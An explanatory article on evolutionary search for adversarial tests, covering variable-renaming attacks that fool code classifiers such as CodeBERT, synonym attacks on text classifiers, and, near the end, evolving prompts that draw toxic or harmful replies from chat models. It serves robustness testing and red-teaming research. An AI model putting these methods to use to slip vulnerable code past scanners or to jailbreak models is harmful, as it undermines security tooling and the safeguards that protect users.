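# Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Search for Adversarial Tests of Code and Language Models

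## What an adversarial test is and how evolutionary search finds one

An adversarial test is an input that a tester selects because the system under test fails on it. The system may be a language model, a smaller classifier that reads source code, or a program that a model has written. Evolutionary search is one way to find such inputs. It keeps a population of trial inputs, scores each one, and builds new ones from those that score best. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed an early form, called evolution strategies, in the 1960s and 1970s for numerical and engineering problems.

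Research papers use the term "adversarial example" more often than "adversarial test". The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes adversarial examples as modified samples that stay similar to the original but change the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. "Adversarial test" is a broader term that also covers tests with no original, such as a unit test that exposes a bug in generated code. The target model is the model that the search is meant to make fail.

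Robustness is the property that these tests probe. NIST, in its AI Risk Management Framework, takes over an international standard under which a robust system can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". That wording leaves open which circumstances count and how to combine the results. An evaluator can average performance over inputs drawn at random, or can take, for each input, the worst result over a permitted set of changes. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, a survey of the field, write the search for the worst case as

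δ* ∈ arg max_{δ ∈ Δ} ℓ( f_θ(x + δ), y )

Here x is the input, y the correct answer, f_θ the model with weights θ, and Δ the set of permitted changes. The loss ℓ grows as the output moves away from the correct answer. For code and text, the plus sign stands for an edit, such as a renamed variable or a substituted word. A model that does very well on average can still do badly in the worst case.

### Why random test sets miss failures

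If a model fails on one input in a thousand, a set of 520 independent random inputs has about a 59% chance (0.999^520) of containing no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works through a test set of this size, which is the size of AdvBench, a public collection of harmful prompts. In her example, an evaluator is undecided between a failure rate of one in a thousand and a rate half as high. A clean result gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77, where 1 would mean no evidence. Clean results are much stronger evidence about common failures. When the two rates are one in a hundred and half that, 458 clean results shift the odds tenfold.

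A directed search uses each result to decide where to look next, so an input on which the target almost fails becomes the starting point for others. This gives it an advantage over random draws only where failures have near-failures around them, because otherwise earlier results don't indicate where a failure might be.

A search that finds a failure proves that the failure exists, but doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would encounter it. If a search finds no failures, that shows only that one method found none within one budget.

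### The evolutionary loop

Dong and colleagues set out a general evolutionary algorithm. Applied to adversarial tests, it comes to this:

```
population <- starting tests
score each member by querying the target
while no member makes the target fail and queries remain:
    parents    <- members drawn with a bias towards high fitness
    children   <- mutations and crossovers of the parents
    drop children that are not valid tests
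    score each child by querying the target
    population <- fittest members of population + children
return the members on which the target fails
```

**Starting population.** The tester may begin with copies of one input, with random variants of it, or with tests that have worked before.

Fitness is the number, or set of numbers, that the search uses to rank its members. Against a classifier, a natural choice is F(z) = 1 − p(y | z), where p(y | z) is the target's confidence in the correct label y on test z. Fitness has to reward partial progress. If it recorded only whether the target failed, all members would tie until the first failure, and selection would have no basis for preferring one over another.

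Sometimes the tester has more than one objective, such as fooling the target while changing little of the code. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) uses NSGA-II for this, a standard algorithm that ranks members by domination. One member dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Members that no other member dominates rank highest.

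**Parent selection.** Fitter members are more likely to reproduce, but most algorithms give the others some chance too. A search that always breeds from the best member soon fills its population with near-copies and stops improving.

**Mutation** changes one member of the population, and **crossover** combines parts of two. Both must produce valid tests, which limits how they can change source code. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* allows mutation to rename identifiers or alter the program's structure, but applies crossover only to the renamings, presumably because splicing two restructured programs could easily break both.

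In **survivor selection**, parents and children compete for places in the next generation. If the best member always keeps its place, the best fitness cannot fall as long as the target stays the same and gives the same output for the same test.

The search stops when it finds a failure, uses up its allotted queries, or reaches a set number of generations.

Evolutionary search requires no derivatives, only a way to edit an input and a way to tell which of two inputs is fitter. This suits code and text, which are discrete. For example, there is no continuous path of variable names from `buf` to `result`. It also suits black-box access, in which the searcher sees the target's outputs but not its weights or gradients. The search depends heavily on how much those outputs reveal. NIST distinguishes score-based attacks, in which the attacker receives confidence values, from decision-based attacks,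 in which the attacker receives only the final label.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a classifier labels short programs as "faulty" or "sound". It receives a function that crashes on any list of more than eight items and correctly labels it "faulty" with confidence 0.91.

```
def copy_items(src):
    buf = [0] * 8
    pos = 0
    for item in src:
        buf[pos] = item
        pos = pos + 1
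    return buf
```

The search is allowed to rename the three local variables `buf`, `pos` and `item`, which doesn't change the function's behaviour. The first generation starts as four identical copies, and mutation renames one variable in each. Changing `buf` to `result` lowers the classifier's confidence in "faulty" to 0.74, changing `pos` to `total` lowers it to 0.83, and the other two renamings barely change it. The two useful variants survive and become parents. Crossover combines their renamings in one child, which lowers the confidence to 0.48. Since there are only two labels, the classifier's output flips to "sound".

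| Generation | Fittest member | Confidence in "faulty" | Fitness | Label given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | original names | 0.91 | 0.09 | faulty |
| 2 | `buf` → `result` | 0.74 | 0.26 | faulty |
| 3 | `buf` → `result`, `pos` → `total` | 0.48 | 0.52 | sound |

The search has used nine queries, one for the original and four for each round of children. With a thousand permitted names for each variable, there are about a billion versions of this function, so random sampling could take far more queries, depending on how many of them fool the classifier. But if the classifier had returned only its label, generations 1 and 2 would have looked the same, and the search would have had no basis for keeping `result`.

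Simpler methods would also solve a problem this small. The black-box attack in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) searches greedily from a single program, trying various renamings at each step and keeping the one that lowers the score most. It allows a limited number of moves that bring no improvement, to escape dead ends. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022) describes an earlier method, the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier, which proposes random renamings and accepts or rejects each one based on the target's label and confidence.

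A population is more useful when the search needs combinations of edits that a single line of descent would miss, or when the tester wants many different failures. Quality-diversity search serves the second aim by keeping the best member found in each of many categories. It is often unclear whether evolution itself caused a given result. Dong and colleagues point out that existing studies tend to vary the representation, fitness function, feedback and query budget together, and they call for more controlled comparisons with other black-box methods.

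Gradient-based search computes how the target's loss would change with each part of the input and edits the input accordingly. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019) does this for variable names, keeping the model's weights fixed. The gradient gives a direction for every step, but computing it requires access to the weights. Reinforcement learning changes the weights of an attacking model so that it produces better tests later. Basic evolutionary search trains no model and produces only a set of tests.

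### Fixed targets and coevolution

In the worked example the classifier never changes, so a fitness of 0.52 means the same thing in every generation. Coevolution gives this up. It is search in which a member's fitness depends on other members that are themselves changing. Dong and colleagues write the case of attacks and defences as a pair of updates:

A_{t+1} = U_A(A_t; D_t) and D_{t+1} = U_D(D_t; A_t)

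A_t is the population of attacks at step t, D_t is the population of defences, and U_A and U_D are the procedures that update them. Each side's scores depend on the current state of the other. An unchanged attack that scored well at step 3 may score nothing at step 10 because the defences have changed. For the same reason, a rising score no longer proves that the attacks are getting better. Researchers can keep track by recording which attacks beat which defences in an interaction matrix, a table of the things being tested against the tests.

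A single project may use both forms. *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (2026) first holds the defending model fixed and runs an evolutionary attacker against it for five generations, which isolates what the attacker can do. It then evaluates the full system, in which the defender also changes. The first experiment shows whether the search improves against a given model. The second must show whether the resulting defender is more robust, including against families of attack from outside the coevolutionary process.

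### Four settings and what decides a failure

Every search needs a way to tell whether the target has failed. An oracle is whatever determines the correct output. A judge is a model or rule that decides whether a language model's answer counts as a failure. Their reliability varies a good deal across the four settings in which researchers run these searches.

The easiest setting is a model that takes code as input. The search applies behaviour-preserving edits, which don't change what the program computes, so the original program's correct label also holds for every variant and serves as the oracle. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* renames only local variables for this reason. The paper also criticises the earlier Metropolis-Hastings method for producing code that no developer would accept, so a test can preserve behaviour and still be of doubtful value.

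Replacing a word in a language model's input can change the meaning of the sentence and therefore the correct answer, so somebody has to check that the old answer still holds. When the model writes free text instead of choosing a label, a judge also has to read the output.

When the object under test is a program written by a model, the test is usually a unit test, which pairs an input with the output a correct program should return. A wrong expected output makes a correct program fail, so the oracle that supplies it needs as much care as the program. *Code-A1* (2026), for example, uses reinforcement learning to train one language model to write code and another to write tests that break that code.

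In the last setting, an attacker faces a defender. The attacker evolves prompts to get a harmful answer from a model that should refuse, which practitioners call jailbreaking. The defender may be the model, a filter in front of it, or both, and it may adapt. Whether an answer counts as a failure depends almost entirely on a judge.

### Counting failures

Attack success rate is either the share of attempts that produced a failure or the share of starting inputs for which the search found at least one. The two can differ widely. If a search makes 200 queries on each of 100 programs and finds 300 failing variants, spread over 60 of the programs, its success rate is 60% by starting input and 1.5% by attempt.

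Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this kind of mismatch in published comparisons of jailbreaks. One study reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for a rival. It counted its own method as successful on a prompt if any of 392 responses succeeded, but allowed the rival only one response per prompt. If each response independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the probability that at least one of 392 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

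Evolutionary search makes many calls to the target, and the number it may make is its query budget. NIST regards keeping the number of queries down as the main challenge of black-box attacks, and says recent methods against classifiers typically use fewer than 1,000. Language models usually sample their answers at random, so a search that makes several hundred queries also gets several hundred random draws, and some of its success may come from the draws alone. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered harmful prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model from Meta, 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. An evolutionary search on a language model therefore has to outperform plain resampling at the same budget before any of its success can be attributed to mutation and crossover.

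The judge's errors also distort the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the true criterion of success, which they call the oracle criterion, from the judge that stands in for it. In their illustration, two systems each fail on half of the prompts, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each system, the expected measured success rates are 0.60 and 0.46. Evolutionary search can make this worse when the judge's verdict is the fitness, because selection then favours inputs that fool the judge as much as inputs that break the target. The error grows as the search runs longer.

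## Searching for code edits that mislead a model

Software teams use models that read code for several tasks. A vulnerability detector, also called a defect predictor, labels a function as vulnerable or safe. A clone detector decides whether two pieces of code do the same thing, and an authorship model identifies who wrote a file. Most published attacks on such models target CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT (which also learns how data flows between variables) and CodeT5, three small open models from 2020 or 2021 that researchers fine-tune for each task.

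These classifiers differ considerably in accuracy before any attack. In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, CodeBERT reached about 97% accuracy on clone detection and 90% on authorship, but only 64% on vulnerability detection, where random guessing would score 50%. A detector this weak probably gets many of its correct answers by a small margin, so a small edit can flip them. Attack success rates hide this weakness because they count only the inputs that the model got right before the edit.

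### Edits that keep a program's behaviour

Renaming is the most common edit, but several others also leave a program's behaviour unchanged. *CoCoFuzzing* (Wei, Huang and colleagues) tests models with ten edits, most of which add code that never runs or has no effect. *HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) also rewrites loops and branches into equivalent forms.

| Edit | Example | What keeps it valid |
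|---|---|---|
| Rename a local variable | `buffer` becomes `queue` | Every occurrence changes, and the new name is legal and not already in use |
| Add an unused variable | a declaration with a random eight-letter name | Nothing reads the variable |
| Add an unreachable branch or loop | an `if` or `while` block | Its condition is always false |
| Repeat an assignment | `x = y` twice in a row | The statement calls no method |
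| Add cancelling arithmetic | `x = 1.0 + 0.1 - 0.1` | The same number goes in and comes out |
| Swap equivalent control flow | `while (1)` becomes `for (;;)` | Both forms run the same body until something exits |

Some of these conditions don't guarantee that an edit preserves a program's behavior. The rule for repeated assignments, as Wei and colleagues state it, would still allow `pos = pos + 1`, which gives a different result when it runs twice. Arithmetic that should cancel out can also change a value, because computers round decimal fractions. For example, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.2 gives 0.10000000000000003 in standard double-precision arithmetic. Such cases may be rare, but when they occur, the original label may no longer apply. Running a program's unit tests before and after the edit would catch many of them.

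In authorship attribution, renaming doesn't change who wrote a file, but it removes some of the evidence, because naming habits are part of a programmer's style. A model that changes its answer after a dozen renamings may therefore be responding correctly to weaker evidence. Vulnerability and clone detection don't have this problem, because the correct answer depends only on what the code does.

### How ALERT finds a misleading name

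*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022) presents ALERT, an attack now used mainly as a baseline for newer ones. ALERT searches in two stages, and only the second is evolutionary.

Before either stage begins, ALERT builds a list of substitute names for each variable. The model's tokeniser splits a name such as `index2dict` into `index`, `2` and `dict`. ALERT then uses CodeBERT, which was trained to fill in blanks, to propose other pieces that fit the surrounding code, and joins them into whole names. It compares each new name with the original by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, the vectors the model uses to represent tokens. It keeps the 30 most similar of the 60 proposals for each occurrence of the variable. Finally, it merges the lists for all occurrences and removes duplicates, reserved words and illegal names.

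This step uses the pre-trained model that the target was fine-tuned from. ALERT never reads the target's own weights, so it counts as a black-box attack, but an attacker who didn't know which pre-trained model the target came from would have to guess.

Next, ALERT ranks the variables by how much the target depends on them. It replaces one occurrence of a variable at a time with an "unknown" marker, records the drop in the target's confidence, and adds up the drops:

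importance(v) = Σ_i ( M(c)[y] − M(c₋ᵢ)[y] )

Here c is the original code, c₋ᵢ is the code with occurrence i of variable v hidden, and M(·)[y] is the target's confidence in the correct label y. A variable that matters little at any one position can still rank high if it appears often.

ALERT's greedy stage starts with the most important variable and tries every substitute for it. If one of them changes the target model's answer, the attack stops. Otherwise, it keeps the substitute that lowered the model's confidence most and moves to the next variable. This stage never reconsiders an earlier choice, so it can miss a pair of names that only work together.

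**Genetic stage.** If the greedy stage fails, ALERT starts a population with one member per variable. Each member renames only that variable, using the best substitute the greedy stage found. In each generation, ALERT makes 64 children, 70% by crossover and 30% by mutation. Crossover takes the renamings up to a random cut-off point from one parent and the rest from another. Mutation gives one variable a random substitute from its list. The fitness is M(c)[y] − M(c′)[y], the drop in confidence from the original code c to the edited code c′. Since M(c)[y] is constant for a given starting program, this ranks members the same way as 1 − M(c′)[y]. The search runs for five generations per variable, with a minimum of ten.

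The genetic stage can help only when a program has at least two variables to rename, because with one variable the greedy stage has already tried every name on the list.

### ALERT's results

ALERT's developers compared it with the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM), the earlier random-renaming method, which originally drew its names from a fixed vocabulary. When comparing success rates, they gave MHM the same substitute names as ALERT so that the results would reflect the search and not the names. The rates below are by starting input.

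| Target and task | MHM with ALERT's names | Greedy stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, vulnerability | 35.66% | 49.42% | 53.62% |
| CodeBERT, clones | 20.05% | 23.20% | 27.79% |
| CodeBERT, authorship | 19.27% | 30.28% | 35.78% |
| GraphCodeBERT, vulnerability | 55.17% | 71.98% | 76.95% |
| GraphCodeBERT, clones | 3.42% | 6.75% | 7.96% |
| GraphCodeBERT, authorship | 32.11% | 46.79% | 61.47% |

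Most of the improvement over MHM comes from the greedy stage. The genetic stage adds an average of 4.8 percentage points against CodeBERT and 6.6 against GraphCodeBERT. Its largest gain is on authorship, which was tested on few programs. The authorship percentages are all consistent with a total of 109 files. If that is the total, the genetic stage misled GraphCodeBERT on 16 more files and CodeBERT on six more.

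Adding the genetic stage produced extra successes but nearly tripled the number of queries. The greedy stage alone used about 83% fewer queries than MHM, and the two stages together used about 50% fewer.

ALERT's developers also asked four programmers to rate the renamed variables in 100 short C snippets, from 1 (very unnatural) to 5 (very natural). ALERT's names averaged 3.95. Names from the original MHM averaged about 2, though the paper gives 2.18 in one place and 1.86 in another. When MHM used ALERT's list of candidate names, its ratings came close to ALERT's. The list therefore affects how natural the result looks much more than the search method does.

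### Whether evolution earns its cost

ALERT's results don't show what another method would have achieved with the genetic stage's queries. *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*, a 2025 benchmark by Wen, Hu and colleagues, comes closer to showing this. It combined three sources of names with seven search algorithms and tested the combinations on four tasks and three models (CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5). The sources were random strings, ALERT's method, which favours names similar to the old name, and a new method, which favours names that keep the embedding of the whole program similar. Three developers also judged which resulting names looked abnormal.

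| Source of names | Greedy: success (queries) | Genetic: success (queries) | Names flagged as abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 45.7% (6,112) | 53.2% (128,656) | 97–100% |
| Similar to the old name | 45.1% (24,916) | 49.3% (155,205) | 6–10% |
| Similar whole program | 51.0% (34,353) | 53.5% (151,979) | 21–35% |

With ALERT's kind of names, genetic search gained 4.1 points over greedy search but used about six times as many queries. Keeping the greedy search and switching to the new source of names gained 5.8 points with less than one and a half times as many queries. Part of that gain may come from having more names to try, because the new method kept 90 names per variable and ALERT's kept 30. The new names were also more conspicuous.

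With ALERT's kind of names, genetic search's average advantage over greedy search comes entirely from one of the three models, GraphCodeBERT, where it led by 12.4 points. On CodeBERT and CodeT5, the two methods were within a tenth of a point of each other. Genetic search did much worse than greedy search on one combination, vulnerability detection with CodeBERT, at 41% against 55%. Nothing in the results explains why the models differ.

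The benchmark includes a random search, which succeeded on 26% of inputs. But the random search made only 824 queries on average, while the genetic algorithm made more than 150,000, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of evolution from the effect of trying more names.

The evidence is better for using evolution alongside other methods. On vulnerability detection, greedy and genetic search each succeeded on a sizeable group of programs where the other failed, roughly a fifth of the total. Wen and colleagues combined a genetic algorithm with a method called RNNS and reached an average success rate of 61.4%, against 53.4% for ALERT's combination with the same names. The two searches ran separately and success by either one counted, so the combination couldn't do worse than the better of the two, but it used both search budgets. The paper's headline improvement over ALERT of "up to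 22.57%" is for the authorship task alone, and reflects a change of names as well as search.

RNNS itself takes a different approach to saving queries. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, collect a large pool of real variable names from public code and place each name in a vector space. When a change of name lowers the target's confidence, the search moves further in the same direction:

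Δ ← (1 − α)Δ + α( E(current) − E(previous) )

seed = E(current) + Δ

E gives the vector for a name, Δ is a running average of past moves, and α is 0.2. The search then queries the target only on the 60 names nearest to the seed, after excluding those that differ too much from the original in meaning or length. It runs up to six such rounds for each variable.

Zhang and colleagues tested 18 fine-tuned models. RNNS had the highest success rate on all of them and needed the fewest queries on eight. Its lead was sometimes very large, as on clone detection against GraphCodeBERT, where RNNS succeeded on 41% of inputs and ALERT and MHM on about 10% each. Much of this advantage probably comes from the pool of names it draws on. In the benchmark by Wen and colleagues, where every method uses the same names, RNNS scored 45.8% and plain greedy search 45.1%.

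Zhang and colleagues also ran particle swarm optimisation, another population-based method, in which members move towards the best solutions found so far instead of breeding. They used their own pool of names. The method's success rate was 6 to 28 points lower than that of RNNS on all three models they tried, and it used four to seven times as many queries. They concluded that this kind of combinatorial search is inefficient when each variable has a very large number of possible names.

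### Searching over names and structure together

HogVul, Yang and colleagues' attack on vulnerability detectors, relies on a particle swarm. The attack searches over names and program structure at once. Each particle is one edited version of the program, and its next move depends on its current direction, the best version it has found, and the best version any particle has found. A second search restructures loops and branches. The two searches share their best result, and when one stops making progress, the other takes over from that result.

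Across three datasets and three models, HogVul succeeded on 75% to 97% of inputs. On average, that is about 26 points more than ALERT, which only renames, and about 25 more than DIP, which only inserts dead code. HogVul can change both names and structure, so any reasonable search with the same options would probably have some of that lead. In an ablation, removing either kind of edit lowered the success rate, which partly supports this explanation.

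The evidence for the particle swarm itself is weaker. Yang and colleagues compare it with greedy search, a genetic algorithm and MHM by plotting how each moves through the space of programs and measuring how similar the members of its final population are. The swarm converged most tightly, but a population can converge on a poor solution, and the comparison gives no success rates for the other algorithms. The swarm result may not conflict with the earlier one, because HogVul takes its vocabulary from ALERT and so has far fewer names to search than RNNS.

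Success rates from different papers are hard to compare, even when the attack, model and data are nominally the same. ALERT's success rate against CodeBERT on the FFmpeg and QEMU functions is 54% in its original paper, 52% in tests by Zhang and colleagues, and 78% in tests by Yang and colleagues.

CoCoFuzzing, by Wei and colleagues, is further from evolutionary search. At each step it tries all ten of its edits and keeps the one that activates the most new neurons in the target model. This requires access to the model's internals, and the chosen edit may not bring the model closer to failing. Even so, the resulting programs cut the performance of three older models by 22%, 28% and 85%.

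### Retraining on the failures

Developers can add the failures to the training data and fine-tune the model again. In the ALERT experiments, the retrained models correctly classified 88% (CodeBERT) and 92% (GraphCodeBERT) of the adversarial programs that had fooled the originals. The experiments did not include a new search against the retrained models, so these figures don't show how well the models would handle new adversarial programs.

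Later work attacked hardened models again. Zhang and colleagues ran RNNS against three of the CodeBERT models that ALERT's developers had hardened. Its success rate was lower than against their own unhardened models on clone detection (13% versus 47%) and authorship (52% versus 73%), but higher on vulnerability detection (95% versus 69%). Wen and colleagues also attacked their own models again after retraining, and attacks using ALERT's kind of names still succeeded on 37% of inputs on average. Retraining on the failures that one attack finds therefore gives some protection, but a good score on those same failures greatly overstates it.

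### How far the evidence reaches beyond CodeBERT

The success rates for ALERT, RNNS, HogVul and the renaming benchmark all come from tests on CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, and they may not hold for the large language models that programmers now use. Repeating the experiments on many commercial chat models would also be difficult, because the searches depend on the target's confidence in the correct label and those models don't provide it.

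One way around this is transfer, in which the tester searches against a small open model and then tries the results on another model. Among the three older models, transfer was modest. Wen and colleagues found that MHM's failures transferred best, with about a third also fooling a second model. But MHM found fewer failures, so as a share of all the original programs, every method transferred at about the same rate, roughly 15%. The same researchers tried some of their authorship tests on ChatGPT, with transfer rates of up to 49%. These figures are very uncertain because the experiment used GPT-3.5 and only ten programs per method and source model.

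The strongest evidence on newer models concerns code search, where a developer types a request and a model ranks code by how well it matches. *Vulnerable Code Search* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) renames identifiers in an irrelevant snippet so that it appears to match a chosen request. It chooses the names with a greedy rather than evolutionary search, using gradients from CodeT5+, a small open model. It also renames functions, which is safe only if every caller changes too.

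The renamed snippets also misled much larger models and closed ones. Wang and colleagues measured the effect by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the correct snippet, so a score of 1 means it always comes first. For Voyage-code-3, a commercial model, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.10 when they replaced a tenth of the irrelevant snippets with renamed ones.

That test made the attack easier, because each request had its own collection of snippets and every altered snippet targeted that request. In a more realistic test, 20 requests shared a collection of 500 snippets, of which 20 were adversarial. The score for Nomic-embed-code, an open model about 60 times larger than CodeT5+, fell from 0.81 to 0.67. The correct snippet usually dropped out of first place but stayed in the top five.

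Wang and colleagues also gave two large language models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro, a description of a function and asked them to find it among many candidates. Accuracy started at 92% to 99%, and altering just two of the wrong candidates lowered it by 14 to 22 points across five programming languages. Names chosen with a small model can therefore mislead much more capable ones. The result provides little evidence about evolutionary search, or whether such models would misjudge a vulnerability after the same kind of renaming.

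Transfer also reduces the number of queries needed for black-box testing. An adapted version of CodeAttack, a greedy query-based method, needed about 10.8 million calls to attack Voyage-code-3 directly on 1,000 pairs of requests and snippets. The transferred attack needed one call per pair and raised the similarity scores about five times as much. To justify querying a commercial model thousands of times per program, an evolutionary search would have to find failures that the transferred attack misses.

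### Whether the edits have to look natural

*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* criticizes MHM for producing code that no developer would accept, and the same criticism applies to many adversarial programs. In the paper's example, MHM fools a detector by renaming `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler` in a one-line function that checks whether a buffer is empty. The paper also cites an earlier finding that reviewers of two large open-source projects rejected 21.7% of patches for bad names or broken conventions. If nobody would accept a program, a model's failure on it may matter little in practice.

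Wei and colleagues reply that a robust model should ignore meaningless code "regardless of its naturalness", but they limit themselves to three edits per program. About 9% of the resulting code is artificial with one edit, and 60% with ten. Earlier research estimated the share of such noise in real projects at about 28%.

Wen and colleagues argue, more practically, that naming conventions vary between teams and countries, so a model that works only with familiar names will serve some users badly. This is a good reason to test unusual but plausible names, but a much weaker reason to test names like `IXSfZ`, which their random method produced.

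How natural an edit needs to look depends on the purpose of the test. A team that wants to know how a detector will perform on the team's own code learns little from edits that use names its programmers would never choose. Someone trying to hide a vulnerability from an automated scanner may not care how the code looks if no person will read it closely. However, a tool that deletes dead code before the scan would remove many crude edits.

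The effect of an edit also depends on the type of model. Against the CodeBERT-era classifiers, random strings worked at least as well as names similar to the original, and the greedy search needed only a quarter of the queries. Large language models were much harder to fool with odd names. When Wang and colleagues dropped the rule that new names must follow the style of the old ones, the loss of accuracy in GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro shrank to between 2 and 6 points, while the embedding models' results barely changed. The more natural edits were therefore the harder test for the two language models. Those edits made the wrong function look relevant to the request, and a developer skimming the results might have chosen it too.

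## Searching for texts and prompts that make a language model fail

Replacing a word in a text can change the correct answer, whereas renaming a variable in code does not. The first evolutionary attacks on language classifiers used synonyms to reduce this risk. Later searches test chat models and rely on a judge.

### A genetic search over synonyms

In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) used a genetic algorithm to attack two small neural networks. One labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither (a task called textual entailment). The attack had access to each network's confidence in every label but not to its weights.

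Mutation replaces one word, using a small greedy search to choose the replacement. The algorithm picks the word to replace at random, favouring words with many close synonyms, and looks up its eight nearest neighbours in a vector space that places synonyms close together. A separate language model ranks these neighbours by how well they fit the surrounding text. The algorithm then tries the best four and keeps the one that most raises the target's confidence in the wrong label.

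The first generation consists of 60 mutated copies of the original text. Fitness is the target's confidence in the label the attacker wants. The fittest member passes unchanged into the next generation, and children fill the other 59 places. Each child has two parents, which the algorithm draws with probability proportional to fitness. At each position in the text, crossover takes the word from one parent or the other at random. This works because all members are versions of the same text, so their words line up. The child then mutates once. The search runs for up to 20 generations and may change at most 20% of the words in a review, or 25% in an entailment sentence.

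The attack succeeded on 97% of 1,000 reviews and 70% of 500 sentence pairs, all of which the networks had classified correctly. A greedy version that applied the same mutation without a population succeeded on 52% of the reviews and changed more words. But the genetic search could make more than a thousand mutations per review, and the greedy version probably made far fewer, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of a population from the benefit of more attempts.

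Alzantot and colleagues also asked 20 volunteers to label 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. The researchers did not run this check on the entailment sentences, where a small change in meaning is more likely to change the correct answer.

### When the synonyms change the meaning

Two years later, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people to rate whether text altered by the same genetic attack kept the meaning of the original, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating was 2.70, below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues had proposed for a valid test. A grammar checker also found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 32% of the examples.

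The two sets of ratings are compatible, because a negative review can stay negative while its details change. The oracle for a sentiment classifier depends only on the label. But the low ratings do undermine the claim that the attack only swaps synonyms.

Morris and colleagues then required replacement words to be much closer to the originals and whole passages to stay closer in meaning, and they rejected any edit that introduced a grammatical error. They set the similarity limits by testing which values people accepted. Under these stricter rules, the average rating for the genetic search rose to 4.11, but its success rate fell sharply. The table gives the results on 1,000 short film reviews against BERT, a widely used language model from 2018. The greedy search comes from TextFooler, a rival attack.

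| Rules for replacing words | Greedy search: success (queries) | Genetic search: success (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's original rules | 91.1% (77) | 95.0% (3,226) |
| Stricter rules | 10.6% (27) | 12.0% (4,432) |

The choice of rules made a difference of more than 80 percentage points, compared with less than four for the choice of search method. A filter this strict presumably also rejects some acceptable replacements, so 12% may underestimate how often a valid failure exists. But most of the original successes depended on edits that people didn't accept as faithful.

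*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared more search algorithms while holding the permitted replacements constant. Its plain greedy search reconsiders every word at each step, whereas TextFooler ranks the words once and works down the list. Compared with this stronger greedy search, the genetic algorithm did slightly worse on long reviews and used three to six times as many queries. On short film reviews, it did one to six points better but used roughly 8 to 15 times as many.

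Particle swarm optimisation and beam search had the highest success rates. Beam search works like greedy search but keeps several of the best edited texts at each step, here eight. The particle swarm's success rate was only 1.2% higher on average, and it needed about six times as many queries. As with variable names, the list of permitted changes mattered more than the search algorithm.

Retraining didn't help much either. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 adversarial reviews to the training data and retrained the network. It classified almost all of those reviews correctly but was no more robust when they attacked it on new ones. Morris and colleagues retrained BERT on examples from TextFooler and from their stricter version of it, and also found no significant improvement.

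### Scoring what a chat model writes

A chat model doesn't provide a label confidence to use as fitness, so a search can score its replies instead. In *How Toxic Can You Get?*, Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025) present EvoTox, which uses one language model to repeatedly rephrase a prompt and an automatic classifier to measure how toxic the target's replies are. EvoTox keeps the rephrasings that draw more toxic replies.

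*ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) extends this idea to a population of prompts. Another language model mutates the prompts, with changes ranging from swapping a single word to rewriting the whole prompt, and also combines pairs of them. A prompt's fitness is the toxicity score, from 0 to 1, that Google's Perspective service gives to the target's reply. Small changes of wording were the most dependable. Large rewrites gave more variable results and made the target refuse more often.

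Early versions of ToxSearch kept a fixed-size population of prompts, which quickly converged on a single topic and failed to produce toxic replies. The published version lets the population grow. A prompt counts as elite if it scores at least 70% of the best score so far, and the search removes prompts that score 3% of the best or less. Because the number of elite prompts isn't fixed, near-copies of one strong prompt can't displace prompts on other topics.

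ToxSearch scores each prompt on a single reply, although the target model samples its replies at random. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have a 1% chance of drawing a very toxic reply. About ten will do so on their only trial, and the search will treat those ten as elite even though they are no better than the other 990. Scoring the best prompts again on new replies would show that many of these high scores were due to chance.

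### Keeping the best prompt in every category

Quality-diversity search deals with convergence by making variety part of the goal. The tester defines a fitness f(x) for each prompt x and a descriptor d(x), which says what category the prompt belongs to. For every category z, the search looks for

x*(z) = arg max f(x), over all x with d(x) = z

MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015, stores its population in a grid. Each cell stands for one category and holds the fittest member found there so far. The algorithm picks a stored member at random, mutates it, and determines the child's fitness and cell. The child goes into that cell if the cell is empty or its current member is less fit. A mediocre prompt therefore stays in the grid until the search finds a fitter one in the same category.

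Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied MAP-Elites to chat models. Their main grid has ten categories of risk, such as fraud or self-harm, and ten styles of attack, such as role play or slang, which makes 100 cells. Each iteration goes through these steps:

1. The search picks a parent prompt at random from the archive and separately picks a cell for the child to compete in.
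2. A language model, the mutator, rewrites the parent twice, once to fit the cell's risk category and once to fit its style.
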